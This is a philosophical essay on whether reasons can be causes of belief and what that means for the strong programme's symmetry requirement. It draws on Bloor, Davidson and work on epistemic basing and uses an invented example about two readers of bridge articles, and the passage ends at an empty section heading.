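# Whether reasons can be causes of belief, and what follows for symmetric explanation

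## The question and the terms it needs

People who change their minds often say that an argument convinced them. Philosophers disagree about whether this identifies a cause of the belief. Some hold that the person's grasp of the argument caused it. Others hold that the person is giving a justification, and that what caused the belief is a separate question. The disagreement matters to the sociology of knowledge, the study of how groups and societies come to hold what they count as knowledge. In the 1970s Barry Barnes and David Bloor, at the University of Edinburgh, developed an approach to this field that Bloor named the strong programme. Its best-known requirement is that sociologists explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones, by the same types of cause. This requirement may be hard to meet if good arguments cause belief.

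Suppose Ana and Ben live in the same county, and each reads a short article about its bridges. Ana's article argues that every bridge in the county from before 1930 rests on timber piles, that the Mill Bridge dates from 1912, and that the Mill Bridge therefore rests on timber piles. Ben's article starts from the same premise about the old bridges, adds that the Ferry Bridge rests on timber piles, and concludes that the Ferry Bridge dates from before 1930. All the premises in both articles are true. Ana's argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Ben's argument has a gap, because its premises do not rule out timber piles under later bridges. The county used timber for those as well, so the piles are no evidence of a bridge's age. Ben does not notice the gap, though his conclusion may still be true. Neither had an opinion beforehand. Each is now confident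 of the conclusion and says, "I was convinced by the argument."

Do the two beliefs have the same type of cause? Both readers followed a text, found no fault in it and believed its conclusion, and a psychologist watching them read might see no difference between them. But only Ana's conclusion followed from what she had read. If both had checked the argument more carefully, she would have kept her belief and he probably would not have kept his. It is not obvious whether this difference is one of the causes of Ana's belief or only part of someone's assessment of it.

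The same question arises for AI risk belief, the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some accounts explain its spread by the strength of the arguments for it, and others by social causes.

### Bloor's four tenets

Bloor set out the strong programme in the opening chapter of *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1991), a book whose first edition appeared in 1976. The philosopher Martin Kusch, in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, reproduces the four tenets and remarks that nobody disputes their central place. In paraphrase they are:

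1. Causality: the sociologist looks for the conditions that bring about belief or states of knowledge.
2. Impartiality: beliefs on both sides of the divisions between true and false, rational and irrational, successful and unsuccessful need explaining.
3. Symmetry: the same types of cause explain beliefs on both sides, for instance true beliefs and false ones.
4. Reflexivity: the sociologist's patterns of explanation must in principle apply to sociology too.

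Bloor's tenet of causality includes the proviso that social causes cooperate with other causes in bringing about belief. Critics have often overlooked this proviso. In *Sociology of knowledge*, Bloor (1998) treats natural reasoning capacities and sense experience as necessary but not sufficient for scientific knowledge, so sociologists study what conventions and institutions contribute. Some scientists had taken the sociologists to mean that social forces determine what scientists believe and that evidence has no influence. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte 2007), Bloor called this a "completely indefensible reading" of the strong programme. He therefore need not deny that Ana's reading, or her reasoning, helped produce her belief.

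Symmetry requires the same kinds of cause for all beliefs, but the particular causes can differ. Shahryari (2021), in *A Tension in the Strong Program*, points to later works in which Bloor explains that he meant this. Ana and Ben, for example, read different articles, so on any account their beliefs had different particular causes.

Kusch illustrates the tenets with a 1979 study by the historian Steven Shapin of phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the mind consists of some 27 to 35 innate faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and that a stronger faculty has a larger organ. Because they thought the skull follows the contours of the brain, they believed they could read a person's character from the shape of the head. Their support came largely from a rising middle class, and Shapin explains part of the doctrine's appeal by that group's interests.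 Traditional philosophy had recognised six faculties. A longer list offered a natural argument for a greater variety of professions and more division of labour, which suited people whom the old hierarchy had held back. But the phrenologists were also curious about the brain as a natural object. They studied it in great detail and were the first to recognise that its grey and white matter have distinct functions. Kusch takes Shapin's account to imply that these observations were also among the causes of their belief. Shapin does not sort the true parts of the doctrine from the false before explaining why people accepted it.

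### Why a historian would want symmetry

A historian who sorts beliefs into true and false before explaining them might attribute the phrenologists' belief about grey and white matter to careful observation, because it is true, and their belief about skulls to class interest, because it is false. But the same people held both beliefs in the same years, and would have defended both by pointing to what they had seen. Her explanations differ because she judges one belief true and the other false. If neuroscientists revised that judgment next year, she would have to revise her account of why people in Edinburgh held these beliefs two centuries ago, although nothing about those people would have changed.

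This is the core of Bloor's complaint. In a passage Shahryari quotes, he warns that if explanations depend on prior evaluations, the causes we think are at work in the world "will come to reflect the pattern of these evaluations". Shahryari connects the warning with the fallibility of present science. Later evidence may overturn any current theory, so it is a poor guide to the type of cause a historian should look for. Bloor was writing against the view, associated with Larry Laudan and Imre Lakatos, that only irrational belief needs a sociological explanation.

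None of this requires the historian to think that phrenology was as good as its rivals. Bloor told Briatte that critics had misread a call for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs as a claim that all beliefs are equally valid. He pointed out that the tenet's wording presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false. A historian of the county's bridge enthusiasts could therefore say that Ben's argument is bad, as long as she didn't use its badness to decide in advance what sort of thing made him accept it.

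This is hard to fault as a rule about the order of work. It gives less support to the further claim that the historian will find causes of the same type on both sides. She might examine Ana and Ben with an open mind and find that the causes of their beliefs differ in type. Readers disagree about how much symmetry demands beyond the rule.

### Justifying reasons and operative reasons

The word "reason" is ambiguous, which causes trouble here. A justifying reason is a consideration that in fact supports a belief, whether or not anyone holds the belief because of it. An operative reason is the consideration because of which a person holds a belief. What Ana read about the old bridges and the date of the Mill Bridge is both her operative reason and a justifying reason. Ben's operative reason is what he read about the piles, but it is not a justifying reason.

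Philosophers draw a parallel distinction for actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of it and may also be why she introduces it. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She would still have a good reason to introduce it, but she would not be acting on that reason.

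The survey article *Epistemic Reasons II* calls reasons for belief "operative" instead of "motivating", because it is controversial whether anything can literally motivate a belief. The term comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In one of the article's examples, Bobby thinks that he will see an old friend again because a fortune cookie said so. This is a poor reason, but it is still an operative one. In another, Jessie has a brain lesion that makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has these beliefs, but it is not her reason for having them. An operative reason must therefore be something that the person takes into account, which many causes of belief are not.

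A person can also have an excellent reason for a belief but hold it for a different reason. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two students who have done equally well in their papers and exams and who both expect an A for the course. One expects it because of her results, the other because he hopes for it. The results justify the expectation in both cases but are operative only in hers. Similarly, a historian who shows that good evidence for a theory was available in 1820 has not yet shown that anyone believed the theory because of that evidence.

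### Credibility and soundness

An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Ana's argument is sound. Ben's is not, because his conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, although they are true. Soundness does not depend on readers, so Ana's argument would still be sound if the newspaper had destroyed every copy of the article.

Sociologists of knowledge use "credibility" to mean that people find a claim believable, whether or not it is true or well supported. A claim is credible to particular people at a particular time. Ana's conclusion is credible to her, and Ben's is equally credible to him. Everyone who hears a sound argument may still find its conclusion unbelievable, as happens fairly often in mathematics classes.

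The strong programme sets out to explain credibility. In a 1982 sentence quoted on the website Future Based, Barnes and Bloor put all beliefs on the same footing with respect to "the causes of their credibility". They could say this without supposing that all beliefs are equally true or all arguments equally sound. Their opponent cannot explain Ana's belief merely by observing that her argument was sound. Soundness is a property of the argument, and he still has to explain how it made a difference to Ana.

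### Three questions

With these terms in hand, the puzzle about Ana and Ben divides into three questions, which people in the debate do not always keep apart:

1. Are reasons causes of belief at all?
2. Does the goodness of a reason add anything to its causal power?
3. Does an explanation that cites a person's reasons break symmetry?

The question whether reasons are causes concerns operative reasons, good and bad alike, so it arises for Ben as much as for Ana. Epistemologists discuss it under the heading of the basing relation, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, they most frequently analyse it as a causal relation, in which the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way. The word "appropriate" is needed to exclude cases like one of Alvin Plantinga's, in which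 a man suddenly sees Sylvia, forms the belief that he sees her, becomes rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for believing that.

Other philosophers have doubted that a reason must cause a belief to be its basis. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer whose faith in the cards convinces him that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer then works through a complicated line of reasoning and sees that it proves the client's innocence, but his feelings about the crime are so strong that only the cards can persuade him. Lehrer thought that the reasoning nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer holds the belief only because of the cards, it seems wrong to say that he knows. Goldman's verdict seems more natural, but a non-causal view would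 have to defend Lehrer's.

Even if reasons are causes, it remains open whether their goodness has any causal effect. Ben formed his belief without the help of a valid argument, but this doesn't show that validity had no effect on Ana's belief, since similar effects can have different causes. A room may go dark because someone has flipped the switch or because the bulb has failed. To settle whether validity affected Ana's belief, one would want to know how she would have responded to Ben's article. If she would have spotted the gap, there is some case for including the validity of her own article in the explanation. The case is much weaker if she would have accepted Ben's article as he did.

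Whether an explanation is symmetric depends largely on what counts as a type of cause. "Reading an argument and accepting it" covers both Ana and Ben, while "grasping a sound argument" covers only Ana. Freedman (2005), in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, complains that Barnes and Bloor never supply a classification of causes. She asks whether a commitment to some standard of reasoning could be the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. But she also reports that Barnes and Bloor accept "evidencing reasons", the debate's term for evidence or argument that someone offers in support of a belief, as causes of belief. Showing that reasons are causes is therefore not enough to refute them. A critic must also show that the reasons behind rational beliefs are a different type of cause from whatever lies behind irrational ones, and Ben's case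 makes this harder because he had reasons too.

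## Davidson's case that reasons are causes

The best-known argument that reasons are causes concerns actions, not beliefs. Donald Davidson made it in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). At the time, many philosophers were convinced that a reason for action could not be a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that, on their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone else to end that consensus, and his view is now the dominant one. With some adjustment, his argument also applies to belief.

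### The case against causes

Davidson's opponents, including A. I. Melden, who wrote on free action, and Peter Winch, the author of *The Idea of a Social Science*, drew on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Their view is most persuasive if we start with what people want to know when they ask why someone did something. Suppose a woman hands a man forty pounds. Describing the nerve signals that moved her arm would give a cause, but her conduct would still be puzzling. Once we learn that she owed him the money, we can see the act as repaying a debt, because we know the rules and customs of lending. Melden's own example was a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. The driver's intention explains the movement by showing that it is a signal, and Melden concluded that causal explanations are "wholly irrelevant to the understanding we seek".

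Another argument concerned meaning. Melden required a cause to be logically distinct from its effect, as the throwing of a rock is from the breaking of a window. A desire to turn on the light does not seem distinct from turning it on. If someone stood beside the switch, with nothing to stop him and no reason not to use it, but never touched it, we would doubt that he had the desire. The connection seems to be part of what we mean by "desire", so nobody had to discover it by observation. Davidson finds versions of this argument in Winch and several other writers of the period.

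Others appealed to laws. When we say that a rock broke a window, we seem to imply that a similar rock would break a similar window in similar circumstances. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré denied that we imply anything similar when we say that a man did something because another man threatened him, since he might do something else next time.

All this looks at least as strong for belief. Ana's premises about the county's old bridges entail her conclusion, and no connection could be closer. An anti-causalist could say that her premises show why her belief makes sense, and that what went on in her head while she read is for physiologists to explain. If that is right, Bloor's tenet of causality would be wrong about every belief that someone holds for reasons.

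### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson agrees that reasons make sense of actions. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. He calls the attitude a "pro attitude" and the pair a "primary reason". Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles and passing whims. They need not be judgments that the action is worthwhile, since a man may want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it a good idea.

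A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In one of Davidson's examples, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. He wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it, which gave him a reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler. The primary reason for an action under a description must therefore include the belief that the action, so described, has the property the agent favours.

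A primary reason also justifies the action, at least in the weak sense that the agent saw something to be said for it. Davidson's opponents thought this justification was enough to explain the action. Davidson replies that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. For example, a man might want to lose weight and think exercise will help, but exercise only because he enjoys the company at the gym. His wish to lose weight makes exercise sensible whether or not it is why he exercises, so saying that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight must add something beyond the fit between the wish and the action.

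Melden's example of a driver presents the same problem. The driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raises his arm. These facts don't establish that he is signalling, because he might have raised his arm to wave to a friend.

Davidson proposes that the reason for which someone acts is the one that caused the action. He does not claim to have proved this. He argues that we understand causal explanation as well as any other kind, and that anyone who thinks reasons explain in some other way should say what it is. An opponent might ask what the man at the gym would have done if he had not wanted to lose weight, but this asks whether his exercising depended on the wish, which is close to asking whether the wish caused it. The challenge is strong, and the early anti-causalists do not seem to have met it.

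### Logical connections between causes and effects

Another objection is that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. Davidson answers that logical relations hold between descriptions, whereas causal relations hold between events. If *A* caused *B*, we can describe *A* as "the cause of *B*". The sentence "the cause of *B* caused *B*" is then trivially true, but *A* still caused *B*. Similarly, calling an injury a burn describes it partly by its cause, and that cause still produced it. We can also describe the driver's movement as a signal, which connects it in meaning with his intention, and the intention is still its cause.

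He also thinks that Melden's side exaggerated the logical connection. "It is soluble and someone put it in water" may entail that it dissolved, because solubility is a disposition that we define by a single test. We do not define desires that way, because people also show a desire in their feelings and in actions for which it is not a reason.

Something similar is true of belief. The propositions that Ana read entail her conclusion, but someone could believe them without believing the conclusion. Davidson remarks in a later essay, "Freedom to Act", that people do not always draw the conclusions their beliefs entail. Another reader could accept both of Ana's premises, put the paper down to answer the door and never think about the piles again. That Ana did draw the conclusion is a further fact, and we can ask what caused it.

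Beliefs and desires are states, not events, but that need not prevent reasons from being causes. We readily say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, which is also a state. There is usually a related event as well, such as the driver noticing his turn coming up or Ana reaching the date of the Mill Bridge.

Davidson replies to Hart and Honoré that we can know that one event caused another without knowing a law that connects them. He is certain that a rock broke the window, because he saw it happen, but he knows no law from which he could predict which blows break which windows. He takes a causal claim to imply only that some law covers the two events under some description, which may be quite unlike the one we started with. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a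 law about events reported on those pages, and the laws of physics aren't stated in terms of hurricanes or catastrophes either.

### Anomalous monism

Davidson developed this answer into a general theory of mind in "Mental Events" (1970). The theory reconciles three principles that seem to conflict:

1. Causal interaction: at least some mental events cause physical events or are effects of them. A ship's approach causes someone to believe that a ship is approaching, for instance.
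2. The nomological character of causality: where one event causes another, a strict law covers them. ("Nomological" means having to do with laws.)
3. The anomalism of the mental: there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Davidson holds that mental and physical events interact, that strict laws cover every such interaction, and that there are no strict laws about the mind. He reconciles these claims by again distinguishing events from descriptions. Events cause one another however we describe them, but a law covers events only under particular descriptions. So the strict law that covers Ana's coming to believe something about the Mill Bridge need not be stated in terms of belief or bridges.

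He argues from these principles that mental events are physical events. Suppose that a mental event causes a physical one. Some strict law must cover the two, and it must be a physical law, because there are no strict psychological laws and no strict laws connecting mental with physical descriptions. The mental event therefore has a physical description, which is all Davidson means by calling it physical. He names the theory "anomalous monism". It is "monism" because there is one set of events, and "anomalous" because no strict laws cover these events under their mental descriptions. The theory does not require all beliefs about bridges to share a physical property. He admits that the proof is only as good as its premises, and he assumes the first two principles.

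He does argue for the third. Suppose we try to say what it is to believe that there is life on Mars without using any mental terms. We might begin with a man who says "Yes" when asked whether there is. But this shows what he believes only if he understands English, means to answer the question and is sincere. Each time we try to fix the definition, we bring in another mental condition. We also have to make his beliefs fit together. If he seems to hold beliefs that plainly conflict, we have some reason to suspect we have misread him, and if the confusion were great enough, we could not say that he believed anything in particular. We therefore use standards of rationality when we decide what a person believes. Physicists also rely on background assumptions, for instance when they measure lengths, but rationality is not among them. Davidson concludes that mental and physical descriptions of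 events cannot match closely enough for a strict law to connect them.

This part of the argument is less secure than the reply to Melden. Even if standards of rationality guide us when we say what people believe, it does not obviously follow that no strict law could connect beliefs with brain states, and Davidson himself says that his argument is not a proof. But a historian who wants to explain a belief by someone's reasons needs only one point from the theory, that a particular causal claim does not depend on a psychological law. She does not need a law about everyone who reads such articles to say that the article convinced Ana. Rough generalisations, such as that people tend to accept a short argument from premises they already believe, would give her claim some support. Kusch brings anomalous monism into his account of the strong programme.

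### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson came to see that an agent can have a reason for an action, and the reason can cause the action, without the agent acting for that reason. In "Freedom to Act" (1973) he imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The want and the belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They are a primary reason for letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally, and so he didn't do it for that reason.

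Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains. In the climber's case the deviation occurs inside him, between his reasons and the movement of his hand. It can also occur outside the agent, as in Daniel Bennett's example of a man who shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. Requiring the killing to follow the route the killer had planned would rule out this case. It is harder to say what requirement would rule out the climber's. Davidson considers requiring that the reasons work through a course of practical reasoning, but he despairs of saying in detail what this involves. He suspects that it would take an account of how people reach decisions when their evidence and desires conflict, and that nobody could give one without using notions such as a good reason for believing something.

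So Davidson has no analysis of acting for a reason in terms of belief, desire and cause. His 1963 argument does not need one, because it shows at most that a reason must cause what it explains, and the climber case is consistent with that. But the case does support his opponents on one point. They had said that causal explanations leave out the rational character of reason-giving, and Davidson ends up saying that a reason must cause an action in a way that meets standards of rationality. The same problem arises for belief in Plantinga's case of the man who sees Sylvia and scalds his leg.

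### Does the content of a reason do anything?

Critics have also argued that on Davidson's theory the content of a mental event makes no difference to its effects, a charge known as epiphenomenalism. Suppose that a stone with a message painted on it breaks a window. The arrival of the message was the same event as the arrival of the stone, so it is true that the arrival of the message broke the window. But a blank stone would have broken it too. If strict physical laws cover Ana's mental events, then perhaps their physical properties alone determine their effects, and what she was thinking about makes no more difference than the message did.

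Davidson can reply with the principle that makes his three claims consistent. On his view, causation holds between events however they are described. If Ana's grasp of the premises is an event in her brain, and this event caused her belief, then her grasp of the premises caused it. He also holds that mental characteristics depend on physical ones, so two events cannot differ mentally without differing physically. If Ana had read a different date for the Mill Bridge, something physical about her would have been different too, and that difference might have led her to a different conclusion.

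This shows that content could matter, but not that it does. The paint on the stone also makes a small physical difference. And the 1963 argument seems to need more than the claim that an event that happens to be a reason was a cause. If the wish to lose weight causes the exercise only in the way that the message breaks the window, we still don't know what it is to exercise because one wants to lose weight. *A cause for concern* makes a version of this objection. It concludes that if Davidson's reply is read in the way that keeps anomalous monism stable, he cannot explain the connection between a reason and an action, and that philosophers should give up the causal view.

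That conclusion seems too strong. One can accept that reasons must be causes and still reject Davidson's account of mental events. The objection does show that anyone who holds that reasons are causes has to explain how content makes a difference. Anyone who thinks an argument's soundness helps to produce belief has the same problem.

### From action to belief

Ana can believe that the Mill Bridge rests on timber piles without wanting it to, and wanting it to would be no evidence that it does. Reasons for belief therefore lack the pro attitude that is half of every primary reason. Davidson nevertheless extends his account to beliefs in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), an essay in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He points out that we believe rain will help the crops on the basis of induction, hearsay or reading. The contents of such beliefs are logically connected with the contents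 of the attitudes that cause them, so a belief can be both a reason for another belief and a cause of it.

The argument about "because" needs little change to apply to belief. Suppose Ana had an uncle who built bridges, and he had already told her what the Mill Bridge rests on. She believes whatever he says about bridges. She then reads the article, follows it and agrees that its argument is good. She now has two reasons for her belief. She may believe it only because of what her uncle said, only because of the article, or because of both. Her reasons support the belief equally well in all three cases, so support cannot distinguish them.

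This question is about the basing relation, and causal theorists answer it as Davidson would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing their view with a causal theory of knowledge or justification. A causal theory of basing identifies the reason for which Ana holds her belief, and that reason may be a bad one.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes some alternatives. On the doxastic account, whether she bases her belief on the article depends on whether it seems to her a good reason for the belief. But the article may seem a good reason even if she believes the conclusion only because of her uncle. Ye's hopeful student may likewise know that his results are good evidence. On the dispositional account, she bases her belief on the article if she would revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. This works better, except when she has two reasons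 and either would be enough. If she lost only the article or only her faith in her uncle, she would keep her belief, so it seems to follow that she bases it on neither. A defender could refine the account, perhaps by asking what she would do without the other reason. Causal theories that define causation as difference-making have the same difficulty with back-up causes, so the difficulty does not count in their favour.

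### Lehrer's lawyer

Lehrer's superstitious lawyer, whom only the cards can persuade, is the standard counterexample to causal theories of basing. As Bondy and Carter explain in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, the lawyer appreciates that his evidence is conclusive, but the evidence is "causally inert" with respect to his belief. They report that the case has divided epistemologists since Lehrer proposed it. Some take it as given that the lawyer bases his belief on the evidence, and look for a theory that allows this. Others deny that he bases his belief on the evidence, or that his belief is knowledge.

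Davidson's argument gives us a reason to side with those who deny it. The lawyer has a reason for his belief, but he does not hold the belief because of that reason. If the cards had pointed to guilt, he would have thought his client guilty, even with the same reasoning in front of him. He is like the man at the gym who has an excellent reason to exercise but exercises for the company.

Lehrer's view that the lawyer has knowledge still has some appeal, because the lawyer can produce the proof and defend every step of it in court. Lehrer aimed his example at causal analyses of knowledge, but even if he is right that the lawyer knows, whether someone knows something is a separate question from why he believes it. On Lehrer's own description, the cards, not the reasoning, explain why the lawyer believes his client is innocent. A sociologist studying this belief would have to mention the cards,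 whether or not the lawyer has knowledge.

Wallbridge argues in *The peculiar case of Lehrer's lawyer* that the case is probably metaphysically impossible, and hopes this will make simple causal and counterfactual accounts of basing available again. It is certainly strange for a man to see that his evidence proves a claim and remain wholly unmoved by it. Davidson's views about interpretation give Wallbridge's claim some support, since Davidson thinks we could not make sense of someone who did not generally respond to evidence. But someone who generally responds to evidence can still fail to do so in a particular case, as a lawyer with strong feelings about one murder might.

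### Irrational beliefs have mental causes too

In "Paradoxes of Irrationality", Davidson considers what causes irrational beliefs if reasons cause rational ones. He sets aside many beliefs that people call irrational. Belief in astrology or witches, for example, may have an ordinary explanation if believers base it on what they take to be the evidence. He is interested in failures of consistency within one person, such as self-deception, wishful thinking and acting against one's better judgment.

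Davidson's simplest example is a young man who very much wishes he had a well-turned calf, and this wish leads him to believe that he has one. He has a reason for wanting the belief, since it gives him pleasure. The wish is a mental state with a content, and it causes the belief, but it is not a reason for what he believes because it is no evidence about his leg. In cases like this, on Davidson's account, the causal relation remains while the logical relation is missing or distorted.

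If we describe the cause as a physical force acting on the young man's brain, we lose sight of the irrationality, because nobody is irrational just for being affected by such a force. But if we describe it as a wish, we expect it to explain the belief as reasons do, and it cannot. Davidson models a solution on how one person can influence another. In his example, he grows a beautiful flower because he wants you to enter his garden, and you come in because you crave a look at it. His wish helped to cause your craving, but it was not your reason for anything. He suggests that one person's mind can also contain partly independent groups of attitudes, each fairly consistent in itself, that affect one another in this way. He finds the same idea in Freud.

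A mental cause that is not a reason does not always produce irrationality. Someone may remember a name by humming a tune, though the tune is not a reason for the name. People who set out to change their own desires may also cause changes that those desires give them no reason to make. Davidson therefore offers his scheme as an account of many common cases of irrationality, but doubts that it gives a sufficient condition.

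On this account, both the young man's belief and Ana's have causes, but the cause of her belief was also a reason for it, while the wish that caused his was not. This gives a critic of symmetry a possible difference in type to point to, though it does not support explaining irrational beliefs by their causes while treating rational beliefs as needing no causal explanation. Nor would the difference separate Ana from Ben. Like an honest believer in astrology, Ben believed his conclusion because of what he took to be evidence, in his case the timber piles as evidence of the Ferry Bridge's age. By Davidson's test, he was mistaken about what his premises supported, but his belief, like Ana's, came from considerations he regarded as reasons for it.

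## Bloor and Barnes on reasons as social causes

Barnes and Bloor can accept most of Davidson's case, including the claim that Ana's reading helped to cause her belief. Her reason explains her belief, but they would still ask why it was a reason for her. The article convinced Ana because she took its statements about old bridges and the year 1912 to settle the matter. Someone who had never learned to rely on newspapers might have read the same words without being convinced.

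The philosopher Mary Hesse thinks one can look for the social causes of beliefs without denying that people have reasons for them. In an essay in *Scientific Knowledge Socialized* (Hronszky, Feher and Dajka 1988), she imagines an anthropologist living among the physicists of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. To make sense of them, the anthropologist has to learn their rules of test and argument and try to understand these as the physicists do. He will find that they want theories to predict successfully and to conform, more or less, to standard logic. A follower of the strong programme can agree that physicists adopt theories for such reasons, but may add that people's accounts of their own reasons are not always accurate, and that the physicists' criteria have social causes, which a historian can investigate.

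Hesse traces this approach to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who asked how logic and concepts such as truth, cause and number come to have authority in a society. He answered that social power gives them this authority, as it does the concept of God in a religious society. Bloor extends this explanation to modern science, which Durkheim had exempted because he thought its methods were the highest product of the evolution of knowledge.

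### Parity and local standards

In "Relativism, Rationalism and the Sociology of Knowledge" (1982), Barnes and Bloor state the idea as an "equivalence postulate". According to this postulate, which Future Based quotes, all beliefs are on a par when we ask what makes people find them credible. Ana's confidence therefore needs explaining as much as Ben's does.

The postulate is compatible with the world influencing belief. In the same essay, as Kusch reports, Barnes and Bloor write that "any differential exposure to reality must be allowed for". It is unclear how much this concedes. Kusch discusses Bloor's account of a dispute between the physicists Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft over whether there are electric charges smaller than the electron's. Bloor grants that electrons helped to cause Millikan's belief in them, but points out that they were also at work in Ehrenhaft's experiments,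 so they cannot explain the disagreement. The philosopher Tim Lewens objects with an example in which Jim enters a cave and sees Bigfoot while John sleeps outside. We can't explain why only Jim believes that Bigfoot is in the cave without mentioning Bigfoot. Barnes and Bloor's concession covers this case. Whether it also covers Millikan and Ehrenhaft depends on how far their experiments exposed them to the same things. Nick Tosh, another critic Kusch discusses, argues that differences in how they set up their apparatus were crucial.

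Barnes and Bloor also make the stronger claim in the 1982 essay that it makes no sense to say some standards are really rational, as distinct from being accepted as rational in some place. Bloor similarly says, in a later reply to critics which Kusch quotes, that no one can prove absolutely that one theory is better than another, and that "there are only locally credible reasons".

One could accept the postulate and reject this claim, because the postulate is about the causes of credibility, not what makes a standard good. Lewens rejects the claim. He agrees that we may be unable to prove to others that our standards are better than theirs, but he points out that standards can be reliable even if no one can show that they are. A woman with good eyesight may be unable to prove it to a stranger who distrusts eyes, but she will still see an approaching bus. This seems a good answer to anyone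 who argues that all reasons are local because we lack such a proof. But Bloor also argues from what it takes for something to be a reason.

### "The Sociology of Reasons"

Bloor wrote "The Sociology of Reasons" (1984) in reply to the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who had separated epistemic factors, such as evidence and argument, from social ones. Bloor thought this a false dichotomy. The passages that Shahryari quotes suggest the following argument:

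1. A consideration moves someone as a reason only if she takes it to support the belief in question.
2. What she takes to support a belief depends on her background assumptions and on how she applies words and rules.
3. She owes these to her training, to the conventions of her community and to its historical circumstances.
4. Nothing else lies behind her reasoning to which its steps must correspond.
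5. So a consideration owes both its power to convince her and its status as a reason to social factors.
6. Epistemic factors are therefore really social factors.

The first three premises are plausible, at least if we allow for the natural reasoning capacities that Bloor recognises. They are enough to show that a sociologist has something to say about Ana's reasons as well as Ben's. Conclusion 6 is much stronger and depends on premise 4. Without that premise, the argument shows only that reasons depend on social factors, and something can depend on a convention without being wholly conventional. For example, the number on a thermometer depends on both the scale its maker chose and the temperature of the room.

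Suppose that Ben belongs to a bridge club whose members all assume that the county gave up timber piles in 1930. The club accepts the piles under the Ferry Bridge as a good reason to think it old, and according to premise 4, that acceptance is all there is to their being a reason. But the county went on using timber after 1930, so the piles are not evidence of the bridge's age. Ben has an operative reason, but his friends' agreement does not make it a justifying one.

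Bloor could reply that we know about the later bridges only from records, and that the records count against Ben only for people who have learned to trust them. This is true, and he could say the same about anything we offered in support of the records. But it shows only that every judgment about evidence relies on assumptions. Whether the evidence is good can still depend on whether those assumptions are true.

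McMullin's contribution to the volume edited by Hronszky and colleagues suggests another answer to premise 4. He argues that scientists have learned from experience which procedures serve their aims, such as insisting on reproducible results. On this view, the standard of reproducibility has a history and scientists pass it on through training, but they kept it partly because it worked. Bloor might reply that scientists also decide together what counts as success. He would then need to show that they have as much freedom in this as his conclusion requires. He and Barnes offer two arguments that might help.

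### Underdetermination

Barnes and Bloor hold that something is evidence for something else only "when set in the context of assumptions which give it meaning". Suppose a diver reports that there is stone below the waterline of the Mill Bridge. Ana's neighbour concludes the article was wrong, while Ana thinks the builders cased the timber in stone to protect it from boats. The report is consistent with both views, and each reader's interpretation depends on their assumptions about how people built bridges in 1912. The example illustrates what philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by evidence, the claim that any amount of evidence is consistent with more than one theory.

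Scientists often say they choose between such theories by asking which is simpler, or which fits better with what they already accept. Bloor replies, in a paper Shahryari summarises, that philosophers disagree about these criteria and about how to recognise a theory that meets them. We therefore still have to explain why a scientist who prefers the simpler theory uses that criterion and not another. Bloor explains this by the consensus of experts. Similarly, he says that a scientist can usually save a theory from unexpected results by adding a suitable assumption, and that she can learn only from the tradition she works in when this has become unacceptable.

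Hesse discusses Brian Wynne's study of physics in late Victorian England. Physicists at Cambridge postulated an ether, a non-material medium that they hoped would also account for matter. They opposed people who wanted to base education and morals on materialist science, and the ether seemed to support a more spiritual view of human nature. Some of these physicists were active in the new Society for Psychical Research. Wynne argues that neither the data nor the tradition of physics required the ether. Physicists in Germany at the time preferred to suppose that bodies act on one another at a distance. Wynne concludes that the ether's appearance in that place and time had causes outside science.

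Hesse's other example is Paul Forman's claim that German physicists gave up causality after the First World War partly because the culture around them was hostile to mechanistic science. John Hendry answered with evidence that quantum physicists were more isolated from that culture than Forman allowed. Historians can therefore test such explanations, as advocates of the strong programme would want.

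But underdetermination is only part of the argument in these studies. Hesse remarks that if Wynne and Forman meant only that logic and evidence did not dictate the theory, hardly anyone would disagree. They also need to show that ordinary inductive reasoning and the local scientific tradition were not enough, and that the peculiarities of individual physicists or accident do not account for the rest. Wynne's comparison with Germany helps but is not conclusive, since the Germans may also have inherited a different tradition of physics.

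### Okasha and Jones

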